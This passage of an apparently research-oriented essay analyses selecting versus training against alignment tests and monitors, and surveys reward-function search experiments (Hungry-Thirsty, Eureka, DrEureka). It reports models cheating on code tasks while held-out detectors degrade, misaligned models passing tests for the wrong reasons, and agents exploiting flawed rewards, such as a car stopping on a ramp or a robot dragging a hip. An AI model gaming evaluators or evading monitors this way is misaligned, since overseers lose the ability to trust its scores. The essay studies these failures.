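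In a milder case, either 20% of the ideas work or none do, with equal probability. Redrawing until a model passes then gives a 35% chance of alignment. In both cases the developer should count the failures and give up at some point. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge's suggestion that models that have gone through more rounds of tuning should receive proportionally more scrutiny, much as statisticians correct for multiple comparisons. This correction is necessary when draws are correlated, though not when they are independent, as MacDermott's are.

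Good ideas may also be rarer and tests weaker. If 1% of ideas work and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. With the original 90% test, the chance would be about 8%, and the developer would need about nine runs on average to get a pass. Requiring a model to pass two such tests with independent errors would raise the chance to 45%, but would take about 56 runs on average, which few developers could afford for a large model.

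A test can also get worse by rejecting good models. FAR.AI's *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that when the data differ from a lie detector's training data, the detector can wrongly flag more honest responses than anyone could review. If 30% of aligned models passed MacDermott's test instead of 90%, a model that passed would have a 25% chance of being aligned.

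None of these changes makes the search exploit the test. The results are worse because there are fewer good models to find or because the test is less informative. A search that learns from earlier scores is a different matter. Suppose the developer studies each failure and adjusts the next run to avoid it. Some adjustments may remove the misalignment, while others remove only the symptom that the test picks up. If all of them are of the second kind, misaligned models pass more often and aligned models are as rare as before:

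| Share of misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent draws) | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 9% |

The last row is essentially MacDermott's figure for training against the test. It is slightly below 10% because a few aligned models still fail. Outer search probably moves down this table more slowly than training does, because each adjustment requires a full training run, whereas training makes many small adjustments within one run. MacDermott acknowledges that ordinary validation in machine learning also uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, and usually aims for the highest score, but claims only that validation is still much closer to random redrawing than training is. That seems reasonable for a few dozen runs, but harder to defend for an automated search with thousands, or for a developer who tests many snapshots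 of one model and adjusts the training until most of the tests pass.

A proposer who knows the test can skip this gradual process. In MacDermott's illustration, Alice and Bob each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker, and they test people by asking them to translate a particular sentence. Alice asks strangers on the street, so the first person to succeed very likely speaks French. Bob advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster, so someone who speaks no French can look up the translation before reaching him.

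Bob's poster represents training against the test, but the same thing can happen in an outer search. A researcher who has read the test, or a language model that saw a description of it in training, may propose objectives whose models pass for the wrong reasons. They can do this without seeing earlier scores or intending to cheat. The share of misaligned models that pass could therefore be high from the first draw, in which case redrawing would be little safer than training against the test.

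### Which tests to hold in reserve

A published reply to MacDermott disputes the sharp distinction between tests that developers train on and tests that they don't. It argues that almost everything a training objective rewards is at least slightly correlated with alignment, so the objective already contains many *proxies* (measurable stand-ins) for it. Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of language models, makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, describing all model training as "taking some proxy for desired behavior and applying optimization pressure to it". On this view, developers have to decide which proxies to train on and which to keep for testing.

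The reply uses the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training on a test can change both factors. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1:9 and the ratio is 9, which gives even odds. Suppose training on the test makes it useless, so the ratio falls to 1. Training would still give better odds than selection if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. If the ratio fell only to 3, a share above 25% would be enough.

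Whether training can raise the share that much depends on details that MacDermott's example leaves out, such as what the rest of the objective favours. If the rest of the objective already gives misaligned models that pass the test 10 units less reward than those that fail, an extra unit for passing will change little, however close their weights are. It also depends on when the penalty is applied. A test may be hard to get around early in training, when the model is weak and its values are still forming, so a penalty at that stage might produce an aligned model that stays aligned. The budget matters too, because a developer who can afford only one run can't train another model if the first fails. In MacDermott's example, a single run has an 82% chance of failing the test, and the developer may have to use the model anyway.

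MacDermott is right that redrawing, unlike training, preserves the test's measured accuracy for the model that the developer keeps, provided the draws are independent and the pass mark is fixed. But the reply is right that this doesn't settle which method produces more aligned models, because a 60% chance of alignment is better than a 50% chance even if the developer knows only the 50% figure. After training on the test, the developer can't tell whether the chance is 60% or 10%, since nearly every model passes in both cases. Only a held-out test can distinguish these cases, which is a strong reason to hold some tests back even if training on others works well.

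The reply also recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which ideas are bad, rather than redrawing blindly. This gets more information out of each run, and it would have rescued the developer whose ideas all fail together. But it is a search guided by test scores and can favour ideas whose misalignment the test misses, so the final model still needs a held-out test.

How much to hold back from training may change over time. *Should you train against the monitor?* considers a developer who can deploy only one model, and tentatively gives a 35% chance that the model should have been trained against its monitor. The answer depends on how much safety comes from the model being aligned and how much from people being able to monitor it. The author expects alignment to provide a growing share of that safety, and would then gradually start training against the monitor.

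### Held-out tests that fail together

A reserved test helps only if it catches misaligned models that the other tests miss. Suppose training against one test has left 10% of models aligned and every model passing. Repeating the training run until a model also passes a second test, one that is right 90% of the time, raises the chance that the model is aligned to 50%. If the second test shares some blind spots with the first and passes half of the misaligned models, the chance is 17%. If it passes 90% of them, the chance stays at 10%.

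*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats this correlation as a central uncertainty. It suggests collecting diverse proxies, training on some, and saving the rest for evaluation, but allows that training on all of them might work if they are diverse enough. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, calls for at least one held-out test, with no training on "anything remotely similar to it". The essay's author partly agrees, but replies that it may be hard to get aligned reasoning in high-stakes situations if training never covers anything close to them. Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, worries that companies will assume a training method is harmless until someone proves otherwise. This worry seems well founded, because nobody would see the harm without a held-out test.

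One reader proposed measuring the correlation directly, by training a model against one of several methods of detecting misalignment on a benchmark called AuditingBench. The experiment would measure how much less the model then misbehaves, and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

Researchers at Aether Research report a similar experiment in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. They trained a small language model a few dozen times on programming problems where cheating was easy. In most runs, they penalized the model when one chosen detector rated its answers as suspicious, and they tracked how well other, held-out detectors could tell cheating from honest work. The model seldom made its cheating look innocent to the strongest detectors. But held-out detectors, including the strongest, sometimes got worse at telling the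 two apart, in some cases because honest answers had begun to look suspicious too. This could happen even when the held-out detector worked differently from the one in the reward. Most detectors also lost a little accuracy in control runs with no penalty, probably because the model's behaviour had changed.

In some cases, a held-out detector gave cheating lower suspicion scores after training but still scored it higher than honest work. A pass mark set before training would then miss cheating that one set afterward could still catch. MacDermott's fixed pass mark therefore works only if a given score means the same thing in every run.

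The experiment used one model, one set of problems and few runs per condition, so its estimates for particular pairs of detectors are weak evidence. The researchers say they couldn't have predicted the pattern, and they recommend relying on a held-out detector only with specific reasons to expect it to keep working. Their results concern inner optimization, because the detector's score was part of the reward. An outer search could similarly weaken a held-out test by favouring objectives whose policies are misjudged by both that test and the one used for selection, but the experiment doesn't show how many candidates that would take. Detectors that got worse tended to do so gradually, so checking them several times during training would reveal the problem sooner. But a developer who adjusts the training after each check is also optimizing against the held-out detector.

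## Experiments that search small sets of reward functions

In a simple enough world, researchers can train an agent under every reward function on a list and see which one scores highest. Several groups have done this in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty, where the evaluator counts exactly what the designers want. These experiments therefore show what a search over reward functions achieves, and what can still go wrong, when the evaluator has no errors to exploit.

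### An agent that has to drink before it can eat

Singh and colleagues built Hungry-Thirsty as a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, with the corners chosen at random for each new agent. Eating satisfies the agent's hunger for one step, but the agent can't eat while thirsty. Drinking relieves thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10% on each step. Over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, fitness goes up by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking itself adds nothing.

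A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. Their agents used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every step. The best reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
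| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the agent receives 0.04 less reward per step when it is thirsty, although fitness ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalized thirst in this way, and only penalties in a narrow range around 0.04 gave an advantage. Some reward functions rewarded relief from thirst so highly that the agents kept drinking and seldom ate. Those would have scored well under an evaluator that counted steps without thirst, but this one counted food, so they scored poorly.

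The thirst penalty probably helps because the agent has limited time to learn. If only eating brings a reward, the agent gets no sign that drinking is useful until it happens to drink, cross the grid and eat, and it must repeat this many times before its estimates for the water reflect the food. With the penalty, the first drink immediately improves its reward. Small negative rewards also encourage exploration. The agent's estimates start near zero, so an action that has brought a negative reward looks worse than one it has never tried. Singh and colleagues think this is why a reward for eating and zero for everything else did very poorly.

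### Making up for a limited learner

In their longer paper, Singh and colleagues report a more extreme case. An agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can't see until it reaches the same square. Each time it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent plans with a model of the world that it learns as it goes, but the model can't keep track of which corridors the agent has already checked. Agents rewarded only for eating, which was the true goal, averaged 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps because they got stuck expecting food where they had found it before. Agents that moved at random averaged 60.5. The best reward in the search gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions that the agent had not recently taken in the same place, and agents trained on it averaged 408.7 worms.

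How much a searched reward helps depends on how limited the learner is. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm from anywhere. They limited how many steps ahead it could plan and searched for the best reward at each depth. At depth 0 the agent acts at random, so no reward helps. At depth 8 it can always plan a route to the worm, and the plain reward for eating is already optimal. At depths in between, the searched reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. If so, a searched reward departs from the goal to compensate for a particular learner's weaknesses, and that departure may be useless or harmful to a stronger learner.

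### Evolving the reward function

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming to search for reward functions beyond a fixed list. This method keeps a population of small programs, makes altered copies of the ones that score best, and repeats. Each program took facts about the agent's situation in Hungry-Thirsty and returned a reward.

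When its only inputs were hunger and thirst, the evolved reward beat the best one from Singh and colleagues' list, because the search could use values that the list had skipped. When Niekum added the agent's position as an input, the search lagged for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward. Adding two or four random inputs slowed the search only a little. In these experiments, a stronger search over a much larger set of reward functions produced agents that did better by the true measure.

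In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) write that searching for a reward function should be most useful when agents face a variety of environments, when the environment changes during an agent's life, or when the agent's life is short. W. Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, comments that their gains look slight in an unchanging world and larger when the world changes or lives are short. This fits the results on planning depth, since a changing world and a short life both make it harder for an agent to learn the task from the plain reward.

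### The same rewards under other learners

A reward function that is best because it compensates for one learner's weaknesses may not be best for another learner. Booth and colleagues tested this in Hungry-Thirsty, which they divided into episodes of 200 steps. They let each of the reward function's four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1, then removed the functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps without hunger throughout training, so a reward function scored well only if agents learned quickly from it.

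They then repeated the experiment with other discount factors (γ) and another learning rate (α), which sets how far each experience moves the agent's estimates. They also compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, three algorithms that train neural networks. Training a network took 3 to 11 minutes, so for this comparison they used only 107 rewards, which experts had written during a study of reward design. The best policy under each of these rewards was the correct one, at least when food and water were in adjacent corners.

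To compare two learners, Booth and colleagues ranked the reward functions under each and computed Kendall's tau (τ) between the rankings. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs of reward functions that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| Learners compared | Rewards | τ | Pairs ranked the same way (ignoring ties) |
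|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

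A coin toss would give 50%, so knowing which of two rewards works better at γ = 0.99 barely helps predict which works better at γ = 0.8. PPO and A2C agree somewhat more, and the same reward was best for both. That reward was the true measure itself, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

The largest difference Booth and colleagues saw between algorithms came from a reward of −0.1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.2 for hungry only, 0.5 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Agents trained on it with DDQN scored 232,055 out of a possible million steps, and agents trained with A2C scored 107. The size of this gap partly reflects luck, because they picked the example for its large gap. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, judging by the midpoints of the intervals they report. The gap was still large,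 but it was little more than half its original size, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

### An example of an overfit reward

In symbols, Booth and colleagues' definition of an overfit reward compares two rewards by the true measure, M. With D₁ for the learners that the designer tried and D for the wider range, r₁ is overfit to D₁ if some r₂ satisfies

E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

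The idea of an overfit reward function comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model is overfit if it does well on its training data and badly on new data. Here the reward functions correspond to the models and the learners to the data.

Their appendix supplies a good example. They took the top rewards at each discount factor and trained 1,000 more agents on each. The two that had ranked first and second at γ = 0.99 averaged, to the nearest thousand:

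| Reward (hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither) | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: −0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 | 98,000 | 107,000 | 101,000 | 102,000 |
| Second: −0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5 | 99,000 | 82,000 | 10,000 | 64,000 |

At γ = 0.99 the two rewards perform too similarly to separate. If D₁ contains only γ = 0.99 and D weights all three discount factors equally, the second reward is overfit, because it is marginally ahead under D₁ and far behind under D. A designer who trained only at γ = 0.99 could not have detected the overfitting.

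The second reward fails at γ = 0.5 because it penalizes a hungry agent more for being not thirsty (−0.1) than for being thirsty (−0.05). Suppose a thirsty agent stands at the water, five steps from the food. If it never drinks, it loses 0.05 on every step, for a discounted total of −0.1. If it drinks and walks to the food, it first loses 0.1 on each of five steps, for a discounted total of −0.194. The food then gives 0.5 per step, but discounting over the five-step walk reduces the total value of that reward to 0.031. The sum is −0.163, so the agent does better by staying thirsty and never eating. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stays thirsty loses 5 in total, and the reward from the food far outweighs the penalties on the walk, so the same reward function produces a good policy.

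The first reward ignores thirst and adds a small penalty to the true measure for every hungry step. It matched or beat the rewards that had won the original searches at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. This result qualifies the rank correlations, which count all 5,196 rewards equally, whereas an outer search keeps only the best. The reward did less well when the learning rate changed, averaging about 54,000 at α = 0.25, compared with 77,000 for the best reward at that rate. Rewards that stay close to the true goal may be safer to reuse, but two rewards are too few to establish that.

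Overfitting to a learner differs from exploiting an evaluator's blind spot. In these experiments the evaluator was the true measure, so a high score always meant that the agent had eaten often. The search correctly identified good rewards for the learners it used, and problems appeared only when the learner was changed.

Booth and colleagues suggest that a designer should define two reward functions, one that states the real problem and another that is tuned along with the learning algorithm's other settings. They add that automated systems that first choose a reward and then tune the learner might do better to search for the reward and the learner's settings together.

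### Newer searches

Searching for a reward function does not always overfit it to the learner. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) describes experiments with reward networks, neural networks that an outer loop trains to supply useful rewards. On several standard control tasks, these networks did not seem to overfit to the learner's settings, such as its learning rate and discount factor, and varying those settings during the search brought no improvement. Transferring the networks to a different learning algorithm was harder, for reasons that were unclear, and the suggested workaround was to stop the outer search early. With early stopping, two types of network made new algorithms learn faster or reach better final performance. Both types added their output to the task's own reward. That may explain why they transferred better than the rewards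 in Hungry-Thirsty, which replaced the task's own reward.

Metoyer (2026) compared a strong and a weak outer search in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, and published the plan before running either. The agents had to solve puzzles with keys, doors and boxes in small grid worlds. Each candidate reward added bonuses for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing something, and twelve numbers controlled the sizes and timing of the bonuses. One search drew 120 candidates at random. The other also tried 120, but used CMA-ES, which draws each batch from near the candidates that have scored well so far. The evaluator was the agent's success rate during training, averaged over two tasks with three training runs on each.

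The guided search appeared to win, with a best score of 0.707 against 0.610. Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each search ten more times per task:

| Search | Scores during the search | Scores on retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Guided (CMA-ES) | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

All three guided finalists scored lower on retraining, and the guided search lost its lead. Metoyer attributes the drop to a winner's curse, the result of selecting on noisy scores from three runs. This is probably right, but it can't fully explain the results, since the best of 120 random candidates should also have had lucky scores, and all three random finalists scored higher on retraining. The two searches used different random seeds, and the random search's retraining seeds may have been easier.

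On a third task that neither search had used, the guided search's winner beat both the random search's winner and agents with no bonus. So the stronger search's results were overstated, but the reward it chose was no worse. Each search was run only once, which Metoyer notes is not enough to rank the methods.

Metoyer also tested the reward function that won the guided search against an exploit that was unavailable during the search. The bonuses come from simulated needs that start each episode half full. An event such as picking up a key lowers the matching need, and the agent receives a bonus equal to the resulting drop in V, a weighted total of the needs. The bonuses in an episode can never add up to more than V's starting value, which was 0.64. Metoyer then gave the agent a free action that sets every need to zero. An agent that uses it on the first step receives the full 0.64 at once.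 Under the winning reward function, the needs for picking up, dropping and opening do not refill, so handling the key or the door earns no bonus for the rest of the episode. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents trained with no bonus.

The evaluator would have scored this failure correctly if it had occurred during the search. But the search never tested any reward function in a world that contained the free action, so nothing selected against reward functions that could be exploited through that action.

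### Stronger learners and flawed rewards

A reward can also have a loophole from the start that only a capable learner finds. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of very different sizes on each flawed reward and compared their scores on it with their scores on a second reward that represented the true goal. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of these the decline was sudden.

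The clearest case involved a self-driving car joining a highway. The true goal included short commutes, but the flawed reward was for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Networks past a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp, so its passengers never arrived. Stopping can earn a higher reward than merging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If the car merges and everyone slows to 28, the average speed is 28. If it stops instead, the other 20 keep going at 30 and the average over all 21 cars is about 28.6.

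Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control of the car left the flawed reward about the same but reduced the true one. The insulin case is less convincing because the larger network's policy reduced patients' health risk, so it counts as a failure only if the true goal is to minimize cost. In four cases, the larger networks caused no decline in the true reward.

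In most cases Pan and colleagues examined, the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated across a policy's runs, so checking the correlation on a few ordinary policies would have given little warning.

Pan and colleagues chose their rewards by hand and ran no outer search, but such a search could select a reward that fails only with a larger network. Training runs take a lot of compute, so a designer may compare hundreds of rewards using small networks and train the large network only on the winner. Average speed could win that comparison without exploiting the evaluator, even if the evaluator is commute time, because the small networks merge. The large network then stops the car instead. Training large networks on the top few rewards before choosing among them would catch this, but would take more compute. It wouldn't catch failures that appear only when somebody later reuses the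 reward with a better algorithm. Screening with small networks can also reject good rewards, since a plain statement of the goal may be too hard for a small network to learn from but ideal for a large one.

Recent studies of language models give conflicting evidence on whether capability makes reward hacking worse. In the programming tasks used by *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that could also describe what the evaluator would accept and how to exploit it. This resembles the sudden shifts reported in 2022. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents working on long tasks. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did much better on hidden tests that checked whether the program worked in real use. The gap between visible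 and hidden scores therefore shrank with capability, though it never reached zero.

The results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether an honest policy can earn the top score. On the highway, stopping the car earns more than any honest policy, so a better learner is more likely to find that exploit. In the coding tasks, a properly built program also passes the visible tests, so a better model can more often earn full marks without shortcuts.

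Judging a reward function without training an agent avoids depending on a particular learner. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) does this by asking a person to rank examples of behaviour and using Kendall's tau to measure how well the reward totals agree with that ranking. In its driving example, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. A person who prefers the parked car disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs that the four behaviours form, giving a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In a small study using Hungry-Thirsty, practitioners who saw these scores were more likely to pick rewards that trained well.

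Muslimani and colleagues' score measures whether a reward prefers the right behaviour, but not whether a given algorithm can learn from it. The experts' 107 rewards all favoured the right policy in the easy layouts and still produced very different results from one algorithm to the next. The score would also miss the highway loophole unless someone had thought to include a car stopped on the ramp among the examples to be ranked.

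## Experiments in which language models write reward code

In Hungry-Thirsty, a reward function was four numbers, and even the evolved rewards used only a handful of inputs. A language model can write a reward as a program that uses any variable in the simulator, which makes ℛ enormous. It can also revise the program after reading the results, so an outer search can test hundreds of candidates without anyone watching how the robot behaves. In most of these experiments, the evaluator is a short formula for speed or task success. Unlike the count of steps without hunger in Hungry-Thirsty, such a formula can leave out much of what the designers want.

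### How Eureka searches

Ma and colleagues' EUREKA set the pattern for later systems. It uses the language model GPT-4 and works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines its variables, such as joint positions and speeds.
2. It writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
3. PPO trains one policy on each program.
4. The fitness function F scores each policy.
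5. GPT-4 receives the best-scoring program, along with statistics from its training, and writes 16 revised versions.

Five rounds produce 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, for a total of 400.

The training statistics give the value of F and of each term in the reward at intervals during training. When Ma and colleagues removed the values for the separate terms and left only F, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing two rounds of 16 programs also gave better results than writing 32 in a single round, so using feedback from earlier scores raised F even when the total number of programs was the same.

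The prompt lists faults for GPT-4 to look for and how to fix them. If F stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole program. If a term hardly changes during training, the learner can't improve it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it. Programs that don't run are a smaller problem, because in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.

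GPT-4 made repairs of this kind while searching for a reward function to make a humanoid run. A term for staying on track had been zero throughout training, so GPT-4 replaced it with a reward for torso height. The height term then stayed at about 3.3 while the speed term climbed from 1 to 204. GPT-4 rescaled both and added a penalty for energy use, and F rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

A fault that doesn't hold back F can survive this process. Ma and colleagues print another exchange as an example of targeted improvement, in which a simulated hand has to spin an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. For a speed ω above 5, the program subtracts

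exp(−10(ω − 5))

from the reward. At a speed of 5.1 the penalty is 0.37, but at 6 it is only 0.00005. It therefore discourages speeds just above the threshold and leaves much faster ones almost untouched. F counts successful rotations in a row, and it rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka scores each candidate on one training run, so the increase may be luck. But F has no term for speed, so nothing in the score counted against the mistake.

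### What the 83% measures

Eureka matched or exceeded expert-written rewards on all nine simulated tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in another. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote these expert rewards, which came with the benchmarks. Eureka's best-known result is that it beat the expert rewards on 83% of the 29 tasks. That percentage equals the 24 tasks on which it matched or exceeded them, so it appears to include ties.

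To make the comparison fairer, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward and averaged the results, which removes much of the overestimate that comes from scoring candidates on a single run. The learner's settings favoured the experts, having been tuned to make the expert rewards work well. But Eureka could draw on 400 candidates per task, while the experts had one finished reward.

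The larger limitation is that F was used both to choose the winner and to grade it, and some of the formulas for F cover little of what the designers wanted. In one task, two simulated hands are supposed to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. An attempt counts as a success under F if the kettle's spout comes within 0.05 of the bucket, in the simulator's units of length, even if no water leaves the kettle. In an experiment that started from the expert reward for this task, one round of Eureka raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91. The new policy was clearly better at bringing the kettle to the bucket, but the score doesn't show whether it poured any water.

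Comparing the winning reward with an expert's would not show whether it exploits the evaluator either. For a robot arm that opens a cabinet, one Eureka reward scored 11.98 on a scale where an expert reward normally scores 1, although the two rewards had a correlation of −0.30. Ma and colleagues take such cases as evidence that Eureka finds ideas that run counter to human intuition. That is plausible for the cabinet, because F checks whether the drawer is open, which is nearly all people want. It is less clear for the humanoid, because F is the distance gained at each step and people also care how a runner moves.

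### Twenty people compare two runners

Ma and colleagues tested the humanoid's F against human judgment in one small experiment. They ran a version of Eureka in which GPT-4 wrote a single reward per round and a person's comments replaced the training statistics. The person described the first policy as a forward squat jump. The second looked like a "duck walk", with alternating legs but a very low torso, and the third hopped on one foot. GPT-4 fixed the hopping but dropped the low-torso penalty it had added a round earlier, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

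Twenty students who had no part in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of the runner from this process and one of the best runner from the ordinary search. Fifteen preferred the runner from this process, although it averaged a speed of 5.58 and the other averaged 7.53. Ma and colleagues describe the slower runner's gait as safer and more stable.

If the students had picked at random, 15 or more would have chosen the slower runner about 2% of the time, so the preference is probably real. But it concerns only one pair of policies, and the two searches differed in several ways. A person steered one search and saw only about five candidates, while F steered the other, which covered 400 candidates in full. The experiment shows that F ranked these two runners in the opposite order to most of the students, but not whether the automatic search would have produced a more likeable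 runner if it had stopped after 16 candidates.

### A winner that fell over outside the simulator

A later project by some of the same researchers comes closest to a direct test. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, trained policies in simulation and then ran them on real robots. One was the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to run forward at 2 metres per second. The fitness function gave the policy

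exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25)

at each step, where v is the forward speed in the simulator. The score peaks at 1 when the robot moves at exactly the target speed. It takes no account of posture, strain on the motors or which parts of the robot touch the ground.

Ma and colleagues explain that plain Eureka is a poor fit for this problem because a policy in a simulator can often score higher by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally. In such cases, a reward that penalizes motor torque produces a lower F, so the search favours rewards without such safety terms. A stronger search then makes the problem worse, because F does not penalize the unsafe behaviour.

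The DrEureka team left F alone and changed the prompt. They told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot, and asked for a steady torso at a height of about 0.34 metres, an upright posture, and smooth leg movements that stay away from the joints' limits. After the search had picked a reward, they also used *domain randomization*, which means training the policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, mass, motor strength and so on. This makes the policy less likely to depend on one set of physical conditions. GPT-4 chose the ranges for these properties, and the team tested 16 sets of ranges on the robot.

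| Reward | Physics in training | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | Fixed | 1.83 | 0.0 |
| Safety prompt | Fixed | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Safety prompt | Randomized, average of 16 sets | – | 1.66 |
| Written by people | Randomized by people | – | 1.32 |

The difference between 0.0 and 1.66 combines two changes, the prompt and the randomized physics. The first two rows are a cleaner comparison because both policies trained with fixed physics and differ in the prompt and the reward it produced. The safety prompt alone raised the result from 0.0 to 1.21, and randomization raised it to 1.66.

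In the simulator, plain Eureka's robot ran with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground. On the real track it fell on its face at the starting line. F still ranked its policy above the other one, which did better on the track. Under F, a robot moving at a steady 1.83 metres per second earns 0.89 per step, and one at 1.70 earns 0.70. If both rewards had come up in the same search, the search would almost certainly have kept the one whose robot couldn't run outside the simulator.

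The winning rewards only partly fit the team's explanation. Plain Eureka's winner did include two terms of the kind that safety-minded engineers use, a penalty for abrupt changes in action and another for rotation. But it had no term for height or posture, so the robot lost little reward by dragging a hip. The winner under the safety prompt multiplied five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness, which makes it hard for speed to compensate for bad posture. A torso 10 centimetres too low cuts the whole reward to 61% of its value, however fast the robot runs.

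Both searches used the same number of candidates, so the comparison shows the effect of better proposals under the same flawed evaluator, not the effect of searching harder. The prompt also described the blind spot to GPT-4, and designers can write such a prompt only for blind spots they know about. Each search contributed one final reward to the comparison, so another run of plain Eureka might have found a reward that transferred.

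A speed near zero on the real robot doesn't prove that a reward was bad. When GPT-4 chose the randomization ranges without guidance, the 16 resulting policies averaged 0.09 metres per second, although they all trained on the safety-prompted reward. Fifteen of them were jerky and dangerous, and many tripped the motors' power protection. Most importantly, the team didn't test the earlier candidates from plain Eureka on the robot. The best of the first 16 candidates may have fallen over too, in which case the later rounds did no extra harm.

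In a second task, a robot hand turned a cube. The simulator's inaccuracies sometimes produced extreme readings of the cube's speed, so the prompt specified a rotation of only about 0.25 radians per second, and the fitness function F gave no extra credit for anything faster. With this cap, a reward whose policy triggered false readings could gain very little from them. On the real hand, DrEureka's policies turned the cube by an average of 4.67 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed setup, but held it for an average of 16.3 seconds, compared with the full 20 for the human-designed setup. Such a cap can protect against an exploit that inflates the score, but it would not have helped with the dragging hip, because that robot was still below its target speed.

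### An evaluator that watches the video

By 2026, language models wrote much better code, but the problem remained. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, reran Eureka with GPT-5 on 12 tasks for a robot arm and four for a humanoid. They checked each winning reward function with two measures. The benchmark's own test recorded whether the robot had achieved the end state, such as a package at its target. For the second measure, which they call *alignment*, GPT-4.1 rated from videos how well the policy had followed the full instruction, and they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

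On the arm tasks, Eureka scored 0.87 for both success and alignment. On the humanoid tasks, it scored 0.52 for success and 0.47 for alignment. The humanoid alignment score is hard to interpret alone, because a humanoid that never reaches the package has also failed to follow the instruction. The problem is clearer in one task, where the humanoid was supposed to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw or kicked the package there instead, and scored 0.28 for alignment.

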